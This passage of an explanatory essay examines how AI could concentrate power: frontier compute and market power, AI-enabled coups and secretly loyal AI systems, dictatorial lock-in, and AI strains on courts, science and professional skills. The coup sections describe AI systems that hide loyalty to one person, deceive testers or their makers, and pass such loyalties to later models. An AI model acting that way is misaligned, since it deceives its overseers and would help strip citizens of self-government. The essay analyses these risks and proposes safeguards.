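An accountant loses little by using a model that is four months behind, but a laboratory whose models speed up its own research could do a lot in that time. If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month lag will mean twice as large a gap in ability.

The cost of training is also relevant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that much recent progress has come from better algorithms.

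By a rough calculation, this is a small amount of computing for a large company. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could perform 10^26 in about two and a half days. A newcomer with 30,000 such chips would need about three months. Epoch AI also observes that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI hardware, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. For now, then, a newcomer could probably rent what it needs.

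A rival with the hardware would still have to know how to use it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of its models, so the cost of final training leaves out most of the cost of learning how to train them. Kaplan's figure weakens the argument from fixed hardware costs, but it makes the argument about privileged research look more important, because a lead based on secret methods could last as long as the company keeps them secret. However, methods can leak or rivals can discover them independently, and the short lag of open-weight models suggests that this happens fairly quickly.

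### When market power becomes power over a society

A firm with market power can charge its customers more or give them less. It has power over a society when it can also make decisions for people who never chose to deal with it, and when neither those people nor their government can refuse.

A high market share alone does not give a company political power. A local electricity company may supply every household in a town and score 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but it doesn't control the town, because a regulator sets its prices and it can't cut off the town hall's electricity to win a dispute. Korinek and Vipra warn that with much more capable AI, market concentration could turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power". For that to happen, checks like those on the electricity company would have to fail.

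A company whose models run a country's tax office, courts and hospitals could threaten to leave if parliament passes a certain law. The government can ignore the threat if it could switch to another supplier within a month, but if switching would take five years, the company has something close to a veto. The time needed to switch is therefore a better measure of this kind of power than the HHI. Open-weight models can shorten it, but only for a government that has the chips and staff to run them. Switching can also take longer after a rapid deployment, if offices dismiss the people who used to do the work without first testing whether the country could manage if the supplier left.

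Governments can still overrule the companies. Anthropic obeyed the US order, and the Dutch government decides which countries may buy ASML's best machines. But a government that controls such a company also gains power over everyone abroad who depends on the company. The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power are all American, so a country that rents its models and data centres from them also depends on the US government, which its citizens can't elect.

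## Seizing political power with AI

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs people to overrule the count, guard the ministries and arrest the opposition, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a president or the head of an AI company would need far fewer people to seize or keep power.

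Suppose that a president needs 50 people to carry out an illegal order, that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and that one refusal stops the plan. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. If AI systems do enough of the work that the president needs only five people, each still with a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply rises to 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

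The weakest assumption in this example is that people decide independently, because people who receive an illegal order look at what everyone else is doing. Suppose that half the time the plot seems to be winning and each person has a 0.1% chance of refusing, while the other half it seems doomed and each has a 9.9% chance. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but all 50 people comply in about 48% of cases, and all five in about 79%. A plotter therefore gains much less by replacing people if they follow one another.

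The example also leaves out that the plotter can choose whom to ask and replace anyone who refuses. In 1973 two senior American officials left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and a third official then dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals still helped turn the public against Nixon.

### What past coups show

In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, says he finds the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups fairly compelling. Singh argues that soldiers dread fighting each other, so in a crisis they mostly join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, for instance by announcing it on the radio. A minority can succeed even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because it is dangerous for soldiers to find out what their colleagues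 think.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by only a few battalions. The premise about cooperation therefore needs some amending, because plotters need other people to go along with them but often get this without winning anyone's approval.

People who seize power seem to need more cooperation to keep it than to take it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would change this, since a government could use it to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

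Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson is more worried about "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power. Venezuela, for example, had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 it was widely regarded as authoritarian. A leader who does this needs loyal judges, legislators and officials, and usually has to offer them an ideology they can support, which AI systems would not need.

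### Three risk factors

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The systems of April 2025 were far less capable than that. They identify three risk factors.

**Loyalty to one leader.** A soldier's loyalty is divided among the constitution, the commander, comrades and family, but a developer could build a military robot that obeys only the head of state. This could happen without a plot. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's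 control of the armed forces, but he isn't confident that its text rules out a robot army that answers only to the president.

Better alignment would not remove this danger, and might increase it, because a would-be dictator needs systems that obey reliably.

**Secret loyalties.** A secretly loyal AI system advances one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve everyone else. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this from a systematic political bias, which testers can detect with good questions, and from a simple backdoor, in which a particular phrase triggers bad behaviour. A secretly loyal system would be more like a spy, who chooses when and how to help. Forethought worries most that if a company used such a system to build later models, the system could pass its loyalty on to them until some ended up in the government or the army.

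In April 2025 Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape detection by anyone who can examine only the models' answers. The paper also mentions a leading public model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior is worrying, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended it, and it falls far short of what a system would need to plan a coup.

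**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might have access to much better AI than anyone else. Industry concentration and the internal use of unreleased models make this more likely. Forethought expects that if one company were far ahead of its rivals, its systems could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A leader could use this advantage to plan political strategy, find legal loopholes, or work out how to get AI systems loyal to them into the army.

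Unlike exclusive access, the first two risk factors depend on governments and armies using AI in important roles. A slower public release could even make exclusive access worse.

### From risk factors to power

Forethought describes several routes to power, and different people could take them:

| Route | Who might take it | What stands in the way today | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
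| Command of automated forces | Head of state, senior officers | Soldiers who refuse illegal orders | Divided command, so that nobody controls enough force for a coup |
| Secretly loyal military systems | Executives of an AI company | Human soldiers operate the weapons | Independent audits and several suppliers |
| Hacking of military systems | Anyone with exclusive access to the best hacking models | Human soldiers can't be hacked | Use of the best models for defence first |
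| Secret build-up of weapons | Company executives, officials | A private army needs many people, who talk | Government oversight of weapons research and factories |
| Conventional military coup | Senior officers | Doubt about whether others will join | Wide access to good strategic advice |
| Dismantling of checks | Elected leader | Judges, officials and opponents | A ban on partisan use of government AI |

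AI could matter in a conventional military coup, even when the soldiers are human. Forethought imagines that most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and that a small group takes control of it. The group could then use the system to tell every officer at once that the coup already has broad support, which would serve the same purpose as the radio stations in Singh's account. Buying AI systems from several companies would help, provided that officers used different ones.

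An elected leader could begin seizing power with AI most easily, because he can do almost everything in the open. He can argue that government AI should follow the elected government, and fight objections one at a time. Cheap AI labour would also let him enforce laws that the state has never had enough staff to enforce, and he could do so selectively against his opponents. If officials resigned in protest, he could replace them with more AI systems. Each step might be legal, or at least arguably so, and soldiers and citizens may therefore never face a single moment when they have to choose a side.

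A company executive would have a much harder time. Davidson points out that the AI's loyalty to the executive would have to stay hidden from employees, customers and the armed forces, possibly for years, and that someone might later invent a test that exposes it. Modern armies also use hundreds of different systems and already look out for foreign sabotage. The executive would also have to be confident that the AI was really loyal, because an AI that can deceive a government might be deceiving its maker too. Davidson thinks this worry would deter fewer people than one might hope, since companies already deploy AI systems without being certain what goals those systems have.

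Pressed for a number on AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, which he called "very made up". He thought some steps were quite likely, such as company leaders using AI to gain a little more influence. As an example, he said Elon Musk had changed the instructions of his chatbot Grok to make it promote political views he liked. He gave perhaps a 40% chance to someone attempting something really egregious, and about the same to the attempt succeeding. Those figures multiply to 16%, and he wondered whether he should add the company and government routes together instead. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger, since he gives the same figure for a takeover by AI itself.

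### Several competing developers

Competition between AI companies is a fairly good defence against secret loyalties. If an army uses one company's system to control a robot and gives another company's system the power to shut it down, a plotter has to subvert both. If each system has an independent 5% chance of being subverted, the chance that both are is 0.25%.

Independence is easier to defend here than in the example of the 50 people. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same person is unlikely to infiltrate every leading company, whereas accidental misalignment could affect all of them at once because they face the same technical problem. Testers also know roughly whose influence to look for. The post counts about 25 people whose hidden influence would be most worrying, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of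 hostile states. Including everyone at the companies with the necessary access raises the count to between 500 and 2,000.

This defence has some gaps. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so two systems might both overlook a third one's hidden loyalty. Competing weapons makers might all use the same company's AI to design their products. And if one company gets far ahead, nobody else will have a model good enough to check its work. According to the post, such a lead is more likely than not, although the leading companies have stayed close together so far.

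Competition among AI companies does much less to stop an elected leader from seizing power, because a president can buy from several companies and demand the same obedience from all their systems. If one company refuses, a rival may want the contract.

### Whether a regime could last for ever

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Past dictatorships offer little evidence that such power would become permanent, because people eventually corrected or defeated the worst of them.

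The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was luck. In a 2005 Econlib preview of a book chapter, he notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He argues that a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because each new leader has to believe in the system as firmly as the last. But a regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from those rivals or fall behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their belief. Caplan therefore most fears both technologies that solve the succession problem and political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

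AI might help a dictator with both problems. A loyal AI workforce wouldn't grow old or lose faith. If it also did the country's research, the dictator could keep his heirs away from foreign ideas without falling behind. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly everything people can, and "lock-in" is a state of affairs that its opponents can no longer change.) Scriptures and constitutions last for centuries, but the people who interpret them change. AI systems could keep exact copies of a founder's aims, compare the copies to correct errors, and keep pursuing those aims long after the founder's death.

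Succession would still cause trouble. If the AI systems obey whoever holds the office, the next ruler can use them to reform the country, and will meet less resistance from officials than Deng Xiaoping did when he reformed China after Mao. If they obey only the dead founder's instructions, nobody can fix those instructions when they turn out badly. The founder would have to specify his wishes correctly at the first attempt, for circumstances he couldn't foresee. This is a form of the alignment problem, which a dictator is no better placed to solve than anyone else.

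Rival countries are a second obstacle. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress could make one country so dominant that a coup there would effectively be a coup over the whole world. But this requires both a successful coup and an enormous national lead. A dictatorship in a weaker country might last only as long as stronger countries tolerated it. Such a dictatorship would be terrible for its people but would leave the rest of humanity free.

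The AI systems a dictator relies on could also fail. If they all run the same software, one fault could disable the police, the army and the tax office at once. If they are secretly misaligned, they may eventually remove the dictator, but people would be no freer afterwards.

A regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century but only about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 0.07%. Defenders of the lock-in argument can reply that the annual risk would fall over time if a regime had eliminated its rivals and watched everyone. This is possible, but no regime has ever demonstrated it.

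Estimates of the chance of lasting totalitarianism are rough. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. The evidence that AI could help someone take power is considerably stronger than the evidence that it could keep them there for ever, and a coup would be an existential catastrophe only if they stayed in power for ever.

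### Fear of someone else's coup

People convinced by these arguments might conclude that they should act first. A president could say that the head of an AI company is about to become too powerful to stop, and put all advanced AI under the president's personal control. The head of the company could say the same about the president, and refuse to let any official inspect the company's models. Both may sincerely believe that they are the safer choice.

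The argument fails because a leader who seizes unchecked power to prevent a rival's coup turns a risk of dictatorship of, say, 10% into a certainty. He might promise to give the power back, but citizens would have no way to make him. Caplan similarly warns that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat.

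Fear of a coup justifies measures that also bind whoever introduces them. For example, a president can require audits of AI companies while accepting that the legislature will see the results and that no president may command the whole robot army. Forethought hopes for agreement on such rules now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. Powerful people who expect to lose a struggle for power have a selfish reason to support the rules, but those who expect to win do not, which is a good argument for settling the rules early.

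A single national AI project could reduce the pressure to race and make models harder to steal, but it would also remove the competitors who might check its models for secret loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed project could still be safer than the present situation, in which very little constrains either companies or presidents. He would prefer several regulated companies.

### Safeguards, proposed and adopted

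Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, secret loyalties or attempts to get round security. It says several people should have to approve important changes to a model, and outside auditors should be able to inspect its training data and inner workings as well as its answers. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, divide command of it among many people, and give the most dangerous weapons an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. More speculatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own country's citizens.

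Following the law is hard in a constitutional crisis, because people disagree about what the law is. If AI systems deferred to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup, but if the systems decided for themselves, someone might find a loophole. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised the opposite worry, that perfectly law-abiding forces could make a state too stable. The United States, for example, began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson accepted this, and said that an automated army would have some answer to such questions built in, even if nobody had thought about them.

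What the robots do when they are unsure also matters. Davidson estimates that control of 10% of an army could be enough for a coup if the other 90% stood aside, so robots that stayed neutral would not protect anyone. Robots that actively defended the legal government might be harder to bluff than soldiers, since they would not have to guess which side was winning. But this protection would depend on how they recognised the legal government.

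Wide access to AI stops a small group from having capabilities that nobody else has, but it can also give those capabilities to terrorists. As a compromise, Forethought proposes making general skills such as strategic advice public, and sharing dangerous ones only with several trusted groups, including auditors and all the major parties in the legislature.

Companies and governments have since adopted measures similar to some on this list, though mostly for other reasons. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice mentions concentration of power but leaves it off the compulsory list of risks. When METR studied Anthropic and other AI companies, it looked for misalignment, not for loyalty to an executive.

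In 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies that run important digital infrastructure early access to its Mythos model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. This is close to Forethought's advice to use hacking skills for defence first. It also meant one private company decided who got the protection.

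## How AI could weaken courts, science and other institutions

Judges, journalists and officials can stop a leader who tries to seize power, but only if their institutions still function. The way people use AI in everyday work could weaken those institutions even if nobody attacks them.

### Signs of degradation

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that institutions consist largely of shared norms, many of them unspoken. In medicine, these norms cover what doctors owe their patients and whose judgement counts. Medicine could therefore decay even if every hospital stayed open.

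An institution that is degrading shows at least one of these signs:

- It does its work worse. Courts might take longer to decide cases, or get more of them wrong.
- People lose good reasons to trust it. If readers can't tell a careful study from an invented one, they have less reason to believe either.
- It can no longer correct its own mistakes, for instance because appeal judges approve rulings without reading them.

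Losing the ability to self-correct is the most serious of these problems, because an institution that can still find and fix its mistakes may recover from the others.

An institution can change without degrading. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, which sensibly turned to preventing birth defects and infant deaths after the polio vaccine succeeded. Opinion polls can't settle whether an institution is degrading, because its popularity doesn't always reflect how well it does its work. A court may lose public support by rightly acquitting a hated defendant, and a newspaper may gain support by flattering its readers while its reporting deteriorates.

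### The argument that normal use does the harm

Readers have downloaded Hartzog and Silbey's article from the research repository SSRN more than 35,000 times. The argument starts from "affordances", the uses that an object encourages, such as lifting a coffee mug to your mouth. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems encourage people to hand over tasks, accept the results and consult a machine when they would once have consulted a colleague. Their argument covers chatbots as well as systems that recognise faces, predict behaviour or moderate content.

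They think this undermines expertise whether or not the AI is right. If it is right, employees practise less, managers see less reason to pay for their skills, and newcomers no longer pick up know-how from their predecessors. If it is wrong, the mistake spreads unless somebody spends time finding and fixing it. One of their examples is Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, which reportedly kept making up studies.

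Hartzog and Silbey's second claim concerns decisions, such as an insurer's choice of which medical bills to pay. When the insurer uses AI to choose, the software's developers have made a moral choice that the patient never sees. They also imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 from someone because its AI system has found unpaid taxes, but can't explain how the system found them. The taxpayer can hardly contest a reason that nobody knows, and nobody can check whether the system would treat a similar person the same way.

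Automation also removes people who might object. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a warning system error. Hartzog and Silbey say an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to defy its superiors.

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. Employees learn an institution's norms by working and arguing with each other, and they get less practice at this if they consult a chatbot that flatters them. The two cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 42% considered the colleague who sent it less trustworthy, and 37% considered them less intelligent. Recipients reported spending an average of nearly two hours dealing with each instance. These findings are self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than direct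 measurements of the organisations' work would be.

None of this requires anyone to misuse AI. Hartzog and Silbey expect managers who are short of time and money to choose whatever looks cheap and accurate, even where it does harm. As people lose skills, contact with each other and chances to object, an institution's rules stop adapting and the public stops accepting them. Some scholars they cite think careful design could keep officials accountable, but Hartzog and Silbey doubt that people would keep up the necessary self-discipline. They therefore consider ethics principles and risk management inadequate, and want to ban some uses, such as facial recognition surveillance.

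The early steps of this argument are plausible, but the last one, from weaker skills and thinner relationships to the death of an institution, has much less support. Hartzog and Silbey offer examples and social theory but no measurements of an institution dying. The claim about expertise may also be too broad, because calculators and searchable legal databases let people hand over tasks, and mathematics and law survived. AI can take over far more tasks at once, so this history is only mildly reassuring.

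AI has now solved long-unsolved mathematical problems, which makes it hard to maintain Hartzog and Silbey's premise that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas. But their worry about people losing skills becomes more serious as AI improves, because people practise least when the machine is almost always right.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026, and Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces his abstract. He thinks they compare AI with ideal institutions, such as transparent courts and universities devoted to free inquiry, when real ones often fall short. He wants them to consider where AI might ease existing problems as well as where it might worsen them.

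A chatbot that makes mistakes gives worse legal advice than a competent lawyer, but a tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between the chatbot and no help. Perlman thinks that both the "death sentence" forecast and the optimistic ones simplify a future that nobody can foresee.

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online law journal. He points out that Perlman's law school is embracing AI enthusiastically and that Perlman acknowledged help from Anthropic's Claude in drafting the reply, though neither fact makes the question a bad one. Horwitz sees a deeper disagreement about method, in which Perlman weighs costs against benefits while Hartzog and Silbey consider the harm so grave and irreversible that it calls for precaution.

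Horwitz also notes that public trust in institutions, and respect for the roles within them, had been falling for years before generative AI, which he says accelerated the decline. In 2020, *New York Times* reporters revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Down* (2022) supports him on trust. It put Americans' average confidence in major institutions at 27%, then a record low, five months before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have caused that drop.

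Hartzog and Silbey last revised their article on SSRN in June 2026, and in the abstract they still call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In March, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discussed the tension between this sweeping diagnosis and the more modest remedies, and the case for AI tools built for a particular institution. If such tools would be safe, much of the harm must come from design and deployment, which is closer to Perlman's view than the title of Hartzog and Silbey's article suggests.

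They could also reply to Perlman that present performance is an incomplete measure. Suppose a benefits office decides more claims correctly after it adopts AI, then dismisses the staff who knew how to spot a wrong decision. The AI would do better in a comparison of error rates, but the office would have lost its ability to notice when the system went wrong. Perlman's question is the right one, as long as the comparison includes an institution's ability to correct itself.

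### Courts: invented cases

A language model drafting a legal document can invent court decisions with plausible names and dates. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with such "hallucinations". Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved a responsible person who had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% cited cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations.

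The New York case of Flycatcher, described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), resembles what Hartzog and Silbey fear. A lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put it through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, as did a later brief. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She also wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing".

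Most penalties are much milder. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Where a monetary penalty was recorded, the median was $3,000. Courts have responded to similar errors with anything from a warning to suspension. An article in Legal Reader raises the concern that this inconsistency tempts people to take the risk. Some of the variation is reasonable, though, because judges have been more lenient with lawyers who promptly admitted the problem.

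UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires people to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The library also cites 2025 research which found that specialist legal tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before they answer.

The burden of checking seems to fall hardest on lawyers with the least support. In a study for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms.

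These cases are evidence that courts can still correct this kind of mistake when somebody notices it, but they don't show how often it goes unnoticed. Charlotin warns that his database does not track every fake citation, and the number of entries may have grown partly because judges are looking harder. A few entries concern judges or prosecutors, which is more worrying than a lawyer's carelessness because the system relies on judges to catch everyone else's errors.

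### Courts: more people without lawyers

The larger strain comes from the number of people who now sue without a lawyer. The table combines yearly counts from eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) with Vaquill's counts of hallucination cases involving lawyers.

| Year | New US federal lawsuits by people without a lawyer | US hallucination cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | about 23,000 a year | not counted |
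| 2023 | 27,370 | 4 |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14 |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 207 |
| 2026 | 29,323 by May | 361 by 10 October |

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer had accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, even during the financial crisis, but by 2025 their share was 16.8%. The increase occurred mainly in cases that depend on telling a well-organised story, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share it flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

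They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to AI at the same time, which left no comparison group. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same increase in about 2.8 million filings, from 11.3% to 16.9%, and is just as cautious about the cause. The timing and the types of case make AI the most likely explanation for much of the increase.

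AI-written complaints may explain only part of the rise in self-represented cases. By a rough calculation, about a third of today's self-represented cases would not have been filed if the old share had persisted, but detectors flag AI text in only about 14% to 18% of sampled complaints. Perhaps many people get advice from a chatbot and then write in their own words, or perhaps something else has also encouraged them to sue.

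Cohen-Sasson found that the average number of cases filed each quarter rose by only 2.9%, because cases with lawyers fell slightly while those without rose by 55%. But cases without lawyers require more work from judges, who must read the documents generously and screen them for hopeless claims. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases. By the spring of 2025, the number per court was 158% above its average before generative AI.

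Shah and Levy compare this with the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily stopped taking stories in 2023 when AI helped increase its submissions fivefold. A magazine can hire editors or pause submissions, but federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

Writing a complaint used to take skill and time, which kept many people out of court. AI has made complaints much easier to write but no easier to judge, so it can overwhelm courts even when judges keep their expertise. Hartzog and Silbey mention this kind of overload, but their argument centres on three other harms.

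Perlman's comparison matters because some of the new plaintiffs would once have had to give up a good claim. So far, AI has done more to help people file cases than to win them. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1% of those cases, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson also found that the plaintiffs won no more often. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Levy thinks success is still very rare.

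People with weaker cases may be more inclined to use AI, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI harms its users. People can also benefit even if the success rate stays flat. If the number of cases doubles and 3% still succeed, twice as many people win. Whether that justifies the extra work for courts depends on how much longer everyone else waits for a decision. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending any faster, so the extra filings leave judges with more open cases at once.

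### Science

Scientists face the same imbalance between writing and checking. The server arXiv lets researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them. In September 2026 it received 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv said that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". As a stopgap, it limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October.

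Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If the limit of two submissions applied to everyone, at least 21,076 people must have submitted that month, so a few people posting dozens of papers each cannot explain the total.

Publishing more papers would help science if the papers were good. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, used changes in writing style to identify researchers who had started using AI. These researchers then posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable researchers. The gains were especially large for those probably writing in a second language, who had long been at an unfair disadvantage.

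But the study also found that good prose had become a less reliable sign of good science. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among papers with signs of AI use, they were less likely to be. Editors who used the quality of the writing to decide what to read first have lost a helpful, if unfair, shortcut. Judges may have the same difficulty with complaints full of citations.

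Some researchers also use AI to write peer reviews, which assess other researchers' papers before publication. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which fits Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that busy people take shortcuts. The study found no similar change at the Nature family of journals, and AI researchers probably adopted the tools earlier than most scientists.

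Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The AI Review Lottery* that reviewers at one leading conference used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviews was AI-assisted. The researchers compared similar papers but did not assign reviews at random, so some hidden difference could explain the gap. If AI is the cause, a borderline paper's acceptance depends partly on whether one of its reviewers happened to use a chatbot.

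The same conference later tested AI that gave reviewers feedback but left them to read and judge the papers themselves. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews and had an AI system privately send the reviewers suggestions, such as replacing a vague complaint with a specific one. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which tended to prefer the revised ones.

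Science is under strain, and AI is very probably a large part of the reason. Science's response has been mixed. A monthly limit applies equally to brilliant and worthless papers, but the experiment with reviewers improved some of the checking. None of these studies measured whether published findings have become less reliable, which is the most important thing to know before concluding that science has degraded.

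### Professional skills

Hartzog and Silbey's claim about expertise is easier to test, because researchers can give people AI, take it away and see whether they have got worse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

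A fall of six percentage points matters because doctors who miss adenomas will fail to prevent some cancers, but it is less certain that AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier in the later period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, so they may have been more tired. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors might instead have become less attentive when the help they expected was missing, which would be easier to reverse.

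AI helps doctors find adenomas during colonoscopy while it is switched on. In *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials covering 18,232 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it.

Suppose both results are right, and using AI lowers a doctor's unaided detection rate by six points, from 35.9% to 29.9%. If *p* is the share of examinations in which AI is available, the overall rate is 44.0*p* + 29.9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 35.9% when *p* is above about 43%. A hospital that used AI for nearly every patient would therefore find more adenomas even though its doctors had become less skilled, and on Perlman's comparison its patients would be better off.

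The calculation leaves out what those doctors do when the AI is wrong. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching is less likely to notice a growth that the software misses, or to realise that an update has made the software worse. A hospital can reduce this danger fairly cheaply by having its doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find.

Beginners may be harmed more, because they never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well in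 the exam as students who had practised without AI.

This partly supports Hartzog and Silbey, since the students lost out by using the chatbot in the most natural way. But it also counts against their view that the harm is built into AI, because a different design of the same technology removed most of the harm. Schools still have to choose the version that makes students work, which students may like less.

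### Elections

Elections work when voters can choose freely, with reasonably accurate information, and the losers accept the result. AI could undermine these conditions by making false material easy to produce and by persuading people one at a time.

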